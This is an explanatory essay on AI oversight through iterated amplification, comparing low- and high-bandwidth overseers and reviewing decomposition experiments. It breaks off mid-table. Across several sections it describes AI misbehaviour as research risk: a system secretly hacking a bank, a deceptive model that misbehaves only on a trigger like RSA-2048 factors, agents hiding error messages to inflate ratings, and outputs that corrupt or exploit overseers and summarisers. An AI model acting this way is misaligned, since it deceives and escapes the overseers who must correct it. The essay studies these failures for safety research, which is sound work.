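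They then have to choose, and seeing only a fragment of the task makes this harder. A worker who sees "Which is likelier, [1] or [2]?" is comparing two ordinary requests. The answer depends on there having been two delays, but nothing in the sentence suggests looking for a second one. If no worker thinks to check the delivery records, the group will pick whichever pattern is most common in English, and the wrong clients may get an apology.

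Dai expects this sort of overseer to be too literal. He notes that people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, so the overseer would misread requests without realising it.

Christiano's workers can partly guard against misreading a sentence by examining what would follow from each reading, how likely anyone is to want to say it, and how else the person might have put it. He sketched this process for a sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still, which Dai had chosen for its subtle ambiguity. He said the workers would have to go a lot deeper than his sketch to find the less obvious reading. He also agreed that a small core of reasoning can't reliably detect ambiguities, so Dai's objection about understanding holds for the early rounds. Christiano said he hoped to find a core that gets better at detecting them as amplification continues,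 but he did not demonstrate one.

Low-bandwidth oversight also raises the question of why the overseer should be a person. Dai argued that if the workers at the bottom can only carry out literal instructions, a programmer might as well write those instructions as code. Christiano gave two reasons for continuing with the approach. First, someone may know a method that works but is far too slow to run, and amplification could turn it into one that can compete. Second, a person answering tiny questions can express far more than hand-written code can. He considered the first reason more important, but it would apply just as well if the overseer were a program.

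### Does corrigibility survive?

The missing draft email is a small example of Dai's most serious worry. He says that when he tries to be corrigible himself, he models the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general, then uses the model to work out what the request means. Next, he looks for an action that balances the request against the user's morals and values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He can't explain how he does most of this, so he doubts that anyone could recover it from fragments. The overseer could try to learn it from outside people, but Dai thinks this would again mean choosing between large, risky inputs and small, uninformative ones. He saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

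In the discussion that followed, Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI system to make some money. The system hacks into a bank without being noticed, because it has not learned that this is against the user's morals. He considered this a failure of corrigibility that is hard to avoid when inputs are small.

Christiano considers the system in this example incompetent rather than incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of getting feedback. He calls these active wrongs "failures of commission" and thinks they are much easier to avoid than ignorance. He expects a reasonably competent system not to hack the bank. If it did, he thinks the mistake would not be bad enough to stop the user from correcting the system.

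Dai then added a note to his essay saying that he had used the word differently from Christiano. The misunderstanding was natural, because Christiano's description of a corrigible system included helping users clarify their preferences and stay in effective control of their resources, which seems to need a good model of the user. Christiano explained that he meant helping to the best of the system's abilities, with no minimum standard. He called Dai's essay a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

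One commenter called the two ideas "intent corrigibility" and "consequence corrigibility". A system with the first never tries to bring about a bad outcome, while a system with the second produces outcomes that people would describe as corrigible. The commenter suspected that an overseer with very small inputs could have good intentions but lack the competence for good outcomes, and that one with larger inputs would have the competence but lack the good intentions. The commenter could not say whether some size in between gives enough of both.

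Under Christiano's definition, then, a system can be ignorant of the user and still be corrigible, which makes Dai's argument much weaker. But corrigibility in this sense also guarantees less than a user may assume. A corrigible system could still empty someone else's bank account by mistake.

Even the narrower property requires some care from the workers. Christiano says they should never ask "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" They should ask for the fastest way to do it corrigibly, or for the pros and cons of each method as they devise it. Otherwise the search for speed may produce a plan that bypasses the user. He also says that a worker who plans backwards from the user's goals and arrives at the step of making sure a "meddlesome human" can't interfere should notice that this step is bad.

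Anyone would notice the step if it were stated in those words, but in meta-execution it might be phrased as "Does [1] make [2] more likely?" Christiano thought keeping the whole process corrigible seemed feasible, though he wasn't sure and expected it to require a bigger tree. So it is still an open question whether the process stays corrigible when the task is split, even in his sense of the word.

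Another commenter argued that a well-meaning system is safe only if it can tell which actions are important enough to check with the user first, and that this takes something close to a human understanding of what matters. Christiano thought that fairly simple arguments about irreversibility and resource use would catch most such cases. An agreement that binds all of someone's future behaviour is obviously a big decision, even if only an expert could say whether it is a good one. This reply is convincing for small inputs too. The workers in the example could follow a rule that anything sent to outsiders needs the owner's approval, and they would then return the draft email to the owner without having to understand the owner.

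### The molecule

Amplification requires that people can split a task and that a model can learn the pieces. Christiano's condition is that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself, and Dai offered a case that seems to violate this condition.

Suppose the task is to predict some property of a molecule. A model trained directly on measurements can learn to do this without any physics, by finding patterns that link structures to results. If an overseer splits the task instead, one of the subtasks will be to simulate the molecule, which is probably much harder to learn than predicting the property, or to discover quantum mechanics if the overseer doesn't already know it.

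The full tree of workers could solve the problem easily, because nothing limits its size. But if the model can't learn to simulate molecules during distillation, the rounds that depend on the simulation get stuck.

Christiano replied that the group doesn't need quantum mechanics any more than the directly trained model does. It only has to find and use whatever structure allows that model to predict well. In some cases this will be a rule of thumb that works for reasons nobody can give. He compared the situation to a sealed box containing a random circuit of 20 gates. Someone who can only feed in inputs and watch the outputs will at some point have to guess and check, however clever they are.

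Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't then train a separate model on the measurements and consult it. Christiano thought the method might end up looking something like that, but added that the group could tell whether such a model was safe only if the group could reproduce or verify most of what the model does internally.

The molecule example changes what splitting has to achieve, but it doesn't show that splitting fails. The scheme's original appeal was that people would supply all the reasoning in pieces they could understand. Once it includes a predictor that nobody understands, the workers have to establish, from a few words at a time, that the predictor does nothing except predict. Christiano acknowledged that this needs its own safety argument.

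### Yudkowsky's challenge

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a group of this kind could never do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, published his answer with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky imagines copies of a clever agent that each run for at most a day. Each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic and can get no further than understanding algebra by the end of the day. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks, without just operating a machine that runs some other intelligence.

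Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce an error f(θ). The slope ∇f shows which direction is downhill. Taking the curvature into account gives a better step d, which solves

H d = −∇f(θ),

where H, the Hessian, is the table of all the second derivatives of f. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, too many to be practical. The Hessian-free method never writes H down. It finds d by repeatedly multiplying H by some vector v, and each product needs only two slopes and a small number ε:

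Hv ≈ [∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)] / ε.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because he knew of no everyday metaphor for it. Someone who has never studied calculus can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but no similar metaphor would let them use the method in a design.

Yudkowsky worries as much about the safety of splitting a task among agents as about what the group can do. He called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order food they like. Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions likewise apply only to what the agent understands. If the group understands Hessian-free optimisation but no member does, no member can tell whether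 the group is using it for good or evil.

Christiano replied that his argument doesn't assume that good members make a good group. In his view, a system goes wrong because a specific process in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them without introducing one, so that nobody needs to steer the group away from evil. When a critic in the comments objected that the pressure to go wrong is always there, he answered that removing it was his goal and that he had not claimed to have done it. His reply gives a condition for the scheme to be safe, but doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's doubt about whether that condition can be met.

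As for ability, Christiano thinks that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. The formula above partly supports this. One worker can ask for the slope at θ, another can ask for the slope at θ + εv, and a third can subtract and divide, without knowing any calculus. But this only shows that a group could use the method once somebody had invented it. The inventor had to see that the full table is unnecessary because the calculation only ever multiplies by it, and it's less obvious how to divide that insight among people who have never seen the table.

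The challenge is even harder for a low-bandwidth overseer. Yudkowsky's agents can spend a day learning algebra, but an overseer who carries nothing from one question to the next can't learn anything on the job. An overseer who already knew calculus could handle this example, but would face the same difficulty with any mathematics they didn't know.

### What short-lived workers can pass on

Two commenters on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* made a related objection about science in general. One was willing to believe that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. But they did not think that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless the ten million acted as human transistors.

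The reason is the time it takes to catch up. If a newcomer needs a day or two to absorb what the others have found, a scientist with a week still has most of it left to add something, while a scientist with ten minutes runs out of time before finishing the notes. Total working time can't be the reason, because ten million ten-minute periods add up to about 190 years.

The low-bandwidth overseer has plenty of time but very little to read, and the commenter saw no real difference between the two cases. Christiano partly agreed. He found the objection hard to believe when comparing a week with a year, but said he could imagine holding that view if each person got less than 100 bits of input. He had proposed 100 bits as the upper end of the range for security.

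The other commenter described the problem as one of "wide" state. Someone searching for a solution keeps in mind where they are now, where they have already looked and what they concluded there. Sometimes this fits into a compact record. For example, the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems with linear constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers, so one worker can carry out a step and hand over the table. The commenter expected creative work in science and engineering to be different. A scientist might spend a week digesting what has happened so far and then leave, and the replacement would spend the next week doing the same.

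Branches of a search can also inform each other. In a game like Go, a player studying one move may discover something that changes their view of another. In a tree where workers report only to the person who asked them, that discovery has no direct route to the worker studying the other move. Christiano replied that the second worker could ask for the whole of the first worker's search as a subquestion. Having people do this would be absurdly wasteful, but distillation would replace most of the work with a single call to a model.

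His more general answer was that the group can spread the state over many workers, as meta-execution does with a long text. One person could be responsible for constraint {A}, another for {B}, and a third could work with "the theory that satisfies both". He asked for an example of scientific understanding that a group could not hold this way. Calculus would not count, because people can distribute anything they can formalise. In his view, intuition mainly helps scientists quickly reach conclusions that they could derive slowly from the formal rules, and amplification is well suited to making up for lost speed.

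This is a good answer for finished theories. To check an observation against the theory, one worker can compare it with {A} and another with {B}. But much of what a working scientist has in mind is not yet a theory. It includes half-formed suspicions, such as a feeling that two odd results have the same cause, and nobody can pass on a constraint they haven't managed to state. The objection still applies to this kind of knowledge, and it is strongest against the overseer with the smallest inputs.

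Christiano thought experiments could settle much of this. In 2018 he saw a good chance that people could learn to break even the design of Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors, and he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he answered, "I think not." He was happy with progress on some easier physics problems, though it had been much slower than he had hoped. He added that if things did not look much better after another year, the reader should count that as further evidence.

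## The case for an overseer who sees the whole task

The losses in Dai's examples come mostly from the limit on what each worker may read, so the simplest way to recover them is to drop the limit. A high-bandwidth overseer would read the owner's whole request about the emails, and a translator would read the whole sentence. Workers would still have to delegate parts of a large task, but each part could be big enough for them to use what they know.

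### What has to be ready first

Saunders argues for this design by pointing to what developers would have to work out before they could start on low-bandwidth oversight. They would need a safe way to cut tasks into tiny pieces, a precise definition of corrigibility, and explicit procedures for questions that people normally settle by judgement, including philosophical ones. His example is decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational. The workers would need a method, which nobody has, for producing the criteria that a good decision theory should meet, along with a set of candidate theories and a starting probability for each.

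A competent person can often decide well without one. An assistant could summarise the relevant factors for the person to weigh, although Saunders warns that this may not work in unusual cases. Developers can therefore build some version of high-bandwidth oversight now, exchanging unsolved problems in philosophy for hard problems in machine learning, where they have far more experience.

Even someone who prefers small inputs has a reason to try large ones first. If people with 15 minutes each can't split a task, people who read three words at a time won't be able to either. If the people with 15 minutes succeed, it may be possible to split each of their pieces further. Saunders also considers high-bandwidth oversight a possible fallback for limited tasks and a limited period if nothing better is ready in time.

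The advantage shrinks as tasks grow. A person reading 200 words a minute for eight hours can read 96,000 words, about the length of a novel. If the task involves more material than that, they depend on replies from people who have read the rest, and may have to work with ideas they don't understand. One participant in the discussion of Saunders's essay pointed out that even 15-minute pieces would require a lot of explicit reasoning. Common sense helps with work that fits into one session, but not with working out how to connect thousands of sessions.

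Competition also favours the larger inputs. In 2019, Dai asked Evan Hubinger, who had worked on overseeing trained models at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, about a plan in which an amplified model inspects its own earlier versions. Dai said the plan seemed to assume a high-bandwidth overseer and asked about a low-bandwidth one. Hubinger replied that a low-bandwidth overseer "seems unlikely to be competitive" and that a filtered version of HCH would probably handle strange inputs better. He also expected the human to drop out fairly early, once the model had learned to split tasks on its own. Dai asked whether anyone had written up the argument and whether Christiano agreed, because Christiano had last given the two designs even odds.

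Hubinger's remark was a judgement without a worked argument, though it fits the translation example.

### How corruption spreads

The main objection to high-bandwidth oversight is that large inputs and large replies both have room for an attack. If a corrupted worker writes a report of several pages, it can repeat the argument that corrupted it to the worker above. Saunders adds that the risk rises with the number of copies.

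Suppose that each copy has a probability p of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n copies becomes corrupted is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. If p is one in a million, this comes to 0.1% for a thousand copies, about 10% for 100,000, 63% for a million and 99% for five million.

One corrupted copy among millions may do little harm if nobody believes it. How far the corruption spreads depends on q, the probability that a corrupted reply corrupts its reader. If every worker asks 16 subquestions, each level up multiplies the risk by about 16q while the risk is small, so corruption tends to die out when q is below 1/16 and grow when q is above it. Suppose q is 50% and only the workers at the bottom can pick up corruption from outside, each with a probability of one in a million. The worker at the top then has about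 a 23% chance of being corrupted with six levels of delegation, and 86% with seven. If q were 5%, seven levels would reduce the risk to about one in five million.

Real risks would not be independent, because an attacker can choose an input that makes p large for everyone who reads it. But the calculation still shows what small inputs would contribute, which is meant to be a lower q as well as a lower p, since a reply of a few words can't contain an argument that needs several pages.

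It may also be possible to keep the tree small enough to be safe. One commenter on Saunders's essay suggested using a high-bandwidth tree to design the core of reasoning for a low-bandwidth overseer, in case people are not clever enough to design it unaided. Another asked whether a corrupted tree might hide an attack inside the core and corrupt the people who checked it. The reply was that a tree of 10²⁰ copies might be very likely to fail, while a tree of 10¹⁵ might not fail and still be large enough for the job. If p were 10⁻¹⁸, the smaller tree would have a 0.1% chance of containing a corrupted copy, and the larger tree would almost certainly contain one. But nobody has measured p, so we don't know how large a safe tree could be.

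### Training against the worst case

Christiano considers small inputs the most likely way to secure the overseer, but he also thinks developers may be able to do without them. They would accept an insecure overseer and train the final model never to fail too badly, even on inputs designed to make it fail. He is mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, rather than benign ones such as a poor translation.

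The most direct technique is adversarial training. A second model or a team of people searches for inputs that make the first model misbehave, and developers train the first model on whatever the search finds. But some failures will remain. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, in which case searching a thousand times as long finds only about ten more. Once deployed, the model will eventually receive far more inputs than the developers tried.

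Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the technique in 2022. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets injured. People then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, some using a tool that helped find them, and the classifier trained on the results. This raised the time needed to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The training didn't harm the classifier's performance on ordinary text. But in Christiano's illustration, the search time doubles from one failure to the next, so this improvement is only one step, and a determined attacker can easily spend 44 minutes.

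A deceptive model could also misbehave only on an input that no adversary can produce. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A model might behave well until someone shows it the two factors, which nobody had published when he proposed the example. An adversary can't construct that input without factoring the number, but the factors may well appear once the model is in use.

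Hubinger develops Christiano's answer to this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without constructing it. An amplified copy of the model then estimates the risk as

P(the situation arises) × P(the model misbehaves, if it arises),

and training pushes the estimate down. The second factor is the harder one to estimate, because the overseer can't run the model on an input it doesn't have. It has to work out the answer from the model's internals, so the method depends on tools for understanding them.

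Hubinger also shows why a clean record in testing is not enough. Suppose that a model behaves acceptably in all of m tests and will take n further actions in use, with the same chance of failure each time. Someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely should now put the probability of at least one unacceptable action in use at

n / (m + n + 1).

This is about 50% if the model takes as many actions in use as in testing. Developers would need about 99 tests for every action in use to reduce it to 1%, but a popular model is likely to act far more often in use than in testing. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell testing from use, which a deceptive model would try to do.

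Christiano's other two techniques are verification and transparency. Verification means searching for a proof that no input makes the model misbehave, which requires a precise definition of misbehaviour. He suggests using a trusted model of the overseer as the definition and extending the proof through each round of amplification. The first round still needs a separate guarantee. One of his ideas is to restrict that round to a small range of questions, which would bring back something like the low-bandwidth limit.

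Transparency means looking inside the model for signs of how it might fail. Christiano argues that a model becomes intelligent only in ways it uses during training, so a clever malign failure must rely on parts of the model that are active on ordinary training data, where inspectors could find them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, continues in this direction. Its method, which is still a research plan, is to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe that resists manipulation, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's researchers want to derive these estimates from the model's structure, at least as accurately as sampling would.

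Probably none of this can replace secure oversight. In episode *17* of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Ziegler describes two parts of the alignment problem, a division he credits to Christiano. The first is that people find it hard to judge a system's actions well enough to train it, and the second is that a single failure may be catastrophic. Worst-case training addresses the second part, but an attack on the overseer belongs to the first. If an output contains an argument that corrupts the overseer, the overseer will approve the output and training will reinforce it.

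Dai raised a similar problem with Hubinger's plan. Training might come across a line of thought that exploits a flaw in the overseer without the model intending an attack, so an overseer looking for bad intentions would find none. Hubinger answered that such a flaw should develop gradually, and that an amplified earlier version of the model could catch it. The overseer could use binary search to find the last good version among a thousand saved ones in about ten checks, and retrain from there. Dai doubted that training would always be gradual, since people can sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the end.

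Christiano himself says that the techniques are much more likely to work if the overseer is significantly smarter than the model. He also thinks that if aligning systems built with present methods proves impossible, the difficulty of worst-case training is one of the most likely reasons. Both designs need worst-case training, because small inputs don't remove weaknesses that come from the training itself. If developers use it as a substitute for small inputs, they still need an overseer whose verdicts they can trust.

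### Summaries at machine scale

In practice, developers give human overseers large inputs. People who rate a chatbot's answers normally read them in full, and AI systems increasingly help by checking or summarizing the work. No major developer appears to limit its reviewers to a few words for security. But the volume of work now limits how much people can review. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent wrote only 1,000 words an hour, 2,500 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

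A person who reads a 300-word summary of that hour's output sees one word for every 100,000 that the agents wrote. Yet the summary is still too long to count as low-bandwidth oversight, because even at the lowest estimate, 300 words carry about ten times the information that Christiano considered unsafe. The reader loses most of the context without gaining the protection that small inputs are supposed to give.

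Who writes the summary matters as much as its length. In episode 33 of AXRP (2024), Scott Emmons, a researcher at UC Berkeley, discusses his work with Lang, Foote, Russell and Jenner on human evaluators who see only part of what a system did. One result of training on their ratings is "deceptive inflation", in which the system makes its performance look better than it was. For example, an agent that installs software could suppress error messages so that the evaluator sees a clean log and rates it highly. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raises the rating.

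A separate AI system could write the summaries, but the agents might learn to exploit that system too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit an AI helper if the helper directly supplies the main system's training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. The risk is lower if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. Amplification may have an advantage because developers could control the optimisation pressure to avoid adversarial inputs. A summariser is more likely to be exploited if its reports determine the agents' rewards.

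An overseer who can open any of the original records, and who checks some of them without warning, can examine any piece of work in full and discover that the summariser left something out. This puts them in a much better position than an overseer who sees only the summary, which is a small input that someone else chose. Christiano's workers also read messages that others wrote, but those others are supposed to be copies of the same cooperative person, and each worker chooses which questions to ask.

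### The decline of interest in meta-execution

While developers adopted AI-assisted review, discussion of meta-execution almost stopped. One reader of Christiano's essay on security amplification searched LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, and found only one passing reference to either term in three years. The reader wondered whether researchers no longer considered the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to work on everything. Another reader answered that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy itself might not behave well.

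*Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question on the same forum, links the wider loss of interest to Ought, an organisation that had tried to split reasoning among people who each had little time. The questioner said that Ought's attempts had failed and made many people pessimistic, but doubted that this counted against amplification in general, since amplification doesn't require every piece of reasoning to be quick. That defence helps meta-execution much less, because meta-execution needs even smaller pieces than the ones Ought tried.

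Christiano's concession that meta-execution can't provide security on its own probably contributed too. But a comment from the 2018 discussion suggests a more practical reason. The commenter thought the field desperately needed worked examples of meta-execution but found it hard to start one. They expected to get stuck and then struggle to tell whether the cause was too little effort, a lack of skill, a bad decision several branches earlier, or a task that nobody could split.

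## Can people or models who each see little do the whole task?

Several teams have tried splitting tasks, first among people and later among language models. None ran Christiano's full procedure, and most gave each worker far more than 100 bits.

### Programming in relay

Ought (2018) built a small web app called Relay for experiments in which people take turns at a problem. The app gave each person a strict time limit but didn't prescribe how to divide the work. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a trial, run from September to November 2018, in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed it to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

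A well-known programming puzzle shows why passing work on is hard. The digits of the cube 41,063,625 (345³) can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125. The goal is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. The solution relies on the idea that two numbers have the same digits exactly when sorting those digits gives the same string. Once someone has this idea, the work is easy to split. One player can write a function that sorts a number's digits, another can write one that groups numbers with matching results, and neither needs to know about the puzzle. But the work can't be split this way until someone has the idea, which may take more than ten minutes.

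A participant in the relay trial reported much the same experience. For some problems they received a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases they spent all ten minutes reading it. They made the most progress when the next step was clear and self-contained, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. This supports the earlier objection that short-lived workers spend their time catching up.

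A person can read about 2,000 words in ten minutes, and these carry about 6,600 bits even at Shannon's lowest estimate. The players could therefore take in more than 60 times Christiano's upper limit, and they still struggled. One of the organisers drew no firm conclusion, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty.

Prystawski's *Discovering and (occasionally) transmitting abstract knowledge in a crafting game* gives a cleaner comparison, between individuals who played 40 rounds and chains of four people who played ten rounds each and left messages for the next player. The individuals made more valuable items as they went on, but the chains did not improve. This may be because some messages helped much more than others. Longer explanations would not necessarily help. The discussion of *solving math problems by relay* mentions an experiment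 in which passing on a theory of how a tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) later gave people much less to read. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. In either case, the expert built an argument for it from subclaims and short quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that counted against each step. Judges rated one step at a time without seeing the others. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims, while others saw one subclaim with its quotes. If the judges found any step unlikely to hold, the whole argument failed.

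Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 of them for true claims, using 2,722 judgements. When the judges saw only the main claim, they were guessing, with a combined accuracy of 55%. Accuracy rose to 65% when they also saw quotes for and against the claim, and to 69% when the argument included subclaims. With subclaims, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results, and separately for each version. A more natural rule, which counts a step as valid if about three quarters of its judges think it probably is, gives an accuracy of 59%. Calling every claim false would have given 51%. With 49 arguments, this difference could easily be luck.

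The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, so no short quote could correct the impression. Ought describes such claims as more than 60% likely given the quote, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

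Judges were also poor at noticing missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims they accepted under the rule that Ought used to study mistakes. In one case, a reviewer was glad that a film was spreading despite a ban in China, and valued its artistic view of history. The false claim was that the reviewer was glad its political message was spreading. Every subclaim sounded relevant, so the judges didn't notice the missing evidence. The workers in the late deliveries example had the same difficulty, because they had no reason to look for a second delay.

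True claims failed when the evidence was indirect. For example, a review may describe strange scenes for two paragraphs without ever calling the film experimental. Together the paragraphs show that it is, but no single quote is enough. Ought expected larger trees of subclaims to help but had not yet tried them.

A single quote of about 200 characters carries around 120 bits at Shannon's lowest estimate, which already exceeds Christiano's upper limit, and the judges usually saw several quotes. The experts who built the arguments had also read the whole review. The trial therefore tested only whether people can check a split that someone else made after reading the full text, and they did poorly even at that.

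### Splits fixed in advance

The puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 had much smaller pieces. In one puzzle besides the lockers, every string of six binary digits has a value of −1, 0 or 1, and the task is to find the total over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each asterisk can be either digit. H replaces the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, asks X for the two totals and adds them. The pattern covers 16 strings, but H reads only two numbers.

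Each question or fact in the five puzzles consists of two to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30, or about 7 to 39 bits. H sees several such messages before answering, so the total is sometimes larger, but still close to the range Christiano had in mind. The puzzles took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Finding the shortest route through a network took the most calls, and it has no obvious halfway point to split at. H had to take X's current suggestion for the first step, compare it with an alternative, and keep the better one.

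Errors also built up with depth in these experiments. H with X's help was slightly less accurate on deeper questions than X alone was on the shallower questions H relied on. X, which learned by imitating H's answers, was slightly less accurate than H with X's help. The losses were small enough for training to continue, partly because H could answer "?" when X's replies contradicted each other.

In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by dividing the task in a fixed way. The model summarised one passage at a time and then summarised the summaries, until only one was left. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. But even a two-page passage carries about 2,000 bits, and a summary drops details before anyone knows which will matter later.

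### The arithmetic of errors

Splitting a task into many steps gives it many chances to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of a thousand steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Having several workers vote on each step greatly improves the odds.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a form of voting that keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

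1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table compares this rule with ordinary majorities when p is 99%. It assumes that voting stops as soon as the result is certain.

| Rule at each step | Average votes per step | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.004% |
| Majority of three | 2.02 | 74% |
| First to lead by two | 2.04 | 90% |
| Majority of five | 3.03 | 99.0% |
| First to lead by three | 3.06 | 99.9% |

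Requiring one answer to lead by a set margin works better with nearly the same number of votes, because it adds votes only when the workers disagree. The required lead also grows slowly with the number of steps. If workers are 99% accurate, a 95% chance of getting every step right requires a lead of three votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion.

This depends on the errors being independent. Suppose workers are perfect on 990 of 1,000 steps and always make the same mistake on the other ten. They are still 99% accurate on average, but the task fails no matter how many vote. Even one step that most workers get wrong can ruin the task, because extra votes on that step make the wrong answer more likely to win, as with an attack.

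### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested their rule on the Towers of Hanoi. The goal of this puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The reasoning models that other researchers tested in 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks when one model had to write out every move.

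Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every vote on every move. Each call included the rules, a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. Every move the system made was correct.

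Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a working low-bandwidth system. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3²⁰ possible positions, so describing one takes about 32 bits, and the previous move adds at most 7. The rules and the strategy are the same in every call, so they count as part of the worker's training rather than its input. Each worker therefore received no more than about 39 bits about the task, well within Christiano's range.

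The result also gives a reason, unrelated to security, for splitting the task into small pieces. If each worker makes m moves per call, two workers agree only if all m moves match, so the number of calls needed for a vote rises steeply with m. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, workers who are 99% accurate per move would cost about 17,000 times as much in total if each made a thousand moves per call instead of one.

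Errors were not fully independent. In an early check on 10,000 random moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both of two runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format helped. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A rambling reply is a sign of confusion, and it is easier to spot when the job should take a line or two. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the question between votes, much as Christiano wanted workers to vary their wording to make attacks harder.

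The puzzle was very easy to split, though, because any worker who knows the strategy needs only the current position and the previous move to find the next one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can come up with one. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. Nobody tried to attack the system, so its success doesn't show whether 39 bits is safe.

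*LEAD* (2026) uses the same kind of isolated step as a baseline on the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Its format separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording the new position. Recording errors are particularly dangerous for isolated workers, because each worker sees only the position it is given and can't tell if the previous worker recorded it wrongly.

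Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models split the task as well. In a preliminary version, some models propose ways to break a task into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest pieces. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but people have known how to split that task for centuries.

### Models that split a text they never read whole

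A stronger test would let the model choose how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The top model receives the text's length and a short piece from its beginning, then writes code to examine the rest. The code can cut the text into pieces, send each piece to another model with a question, and store the replies. If the code prints a long result, the top model sees only the start of it. The stored text works much like the pointers in meta-execution.

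The method, with GPT-5 delegating to the smaller GPT-5 mini, did best on questions that depend on nearly all of the text. In one test, the model must find every pair of entries in a long list that meets some condition. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. It scored 43.9 when the list was stored outside its input and it had no other models to call. Its score rose to 58.0 with one level of delegation and 76.0 with three.

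On other tests, delegation added little. On questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, GPT-5 scored 88.0% with the text stored outside its context window and no delegation, and 91.3% with one level of delegation. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that could read the documents from a file, scored 94.0%. When the answer is in a few places, the main task is finding them, and a search does that well enough.

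Delegation can also multiply mistakes. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with an open model, Qwen3-Coder, which often made errors in its code. On a test of labelling and counting the lines of a text, its score fell from 48.0 with one level of delegation to 26.0 with two, because the models it called made the same sort of errors.

The most relevant results come from hard reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 alone, the recursive version, and the recursive version with hints about how to split the problems. The table shows the percentage each solved.

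| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
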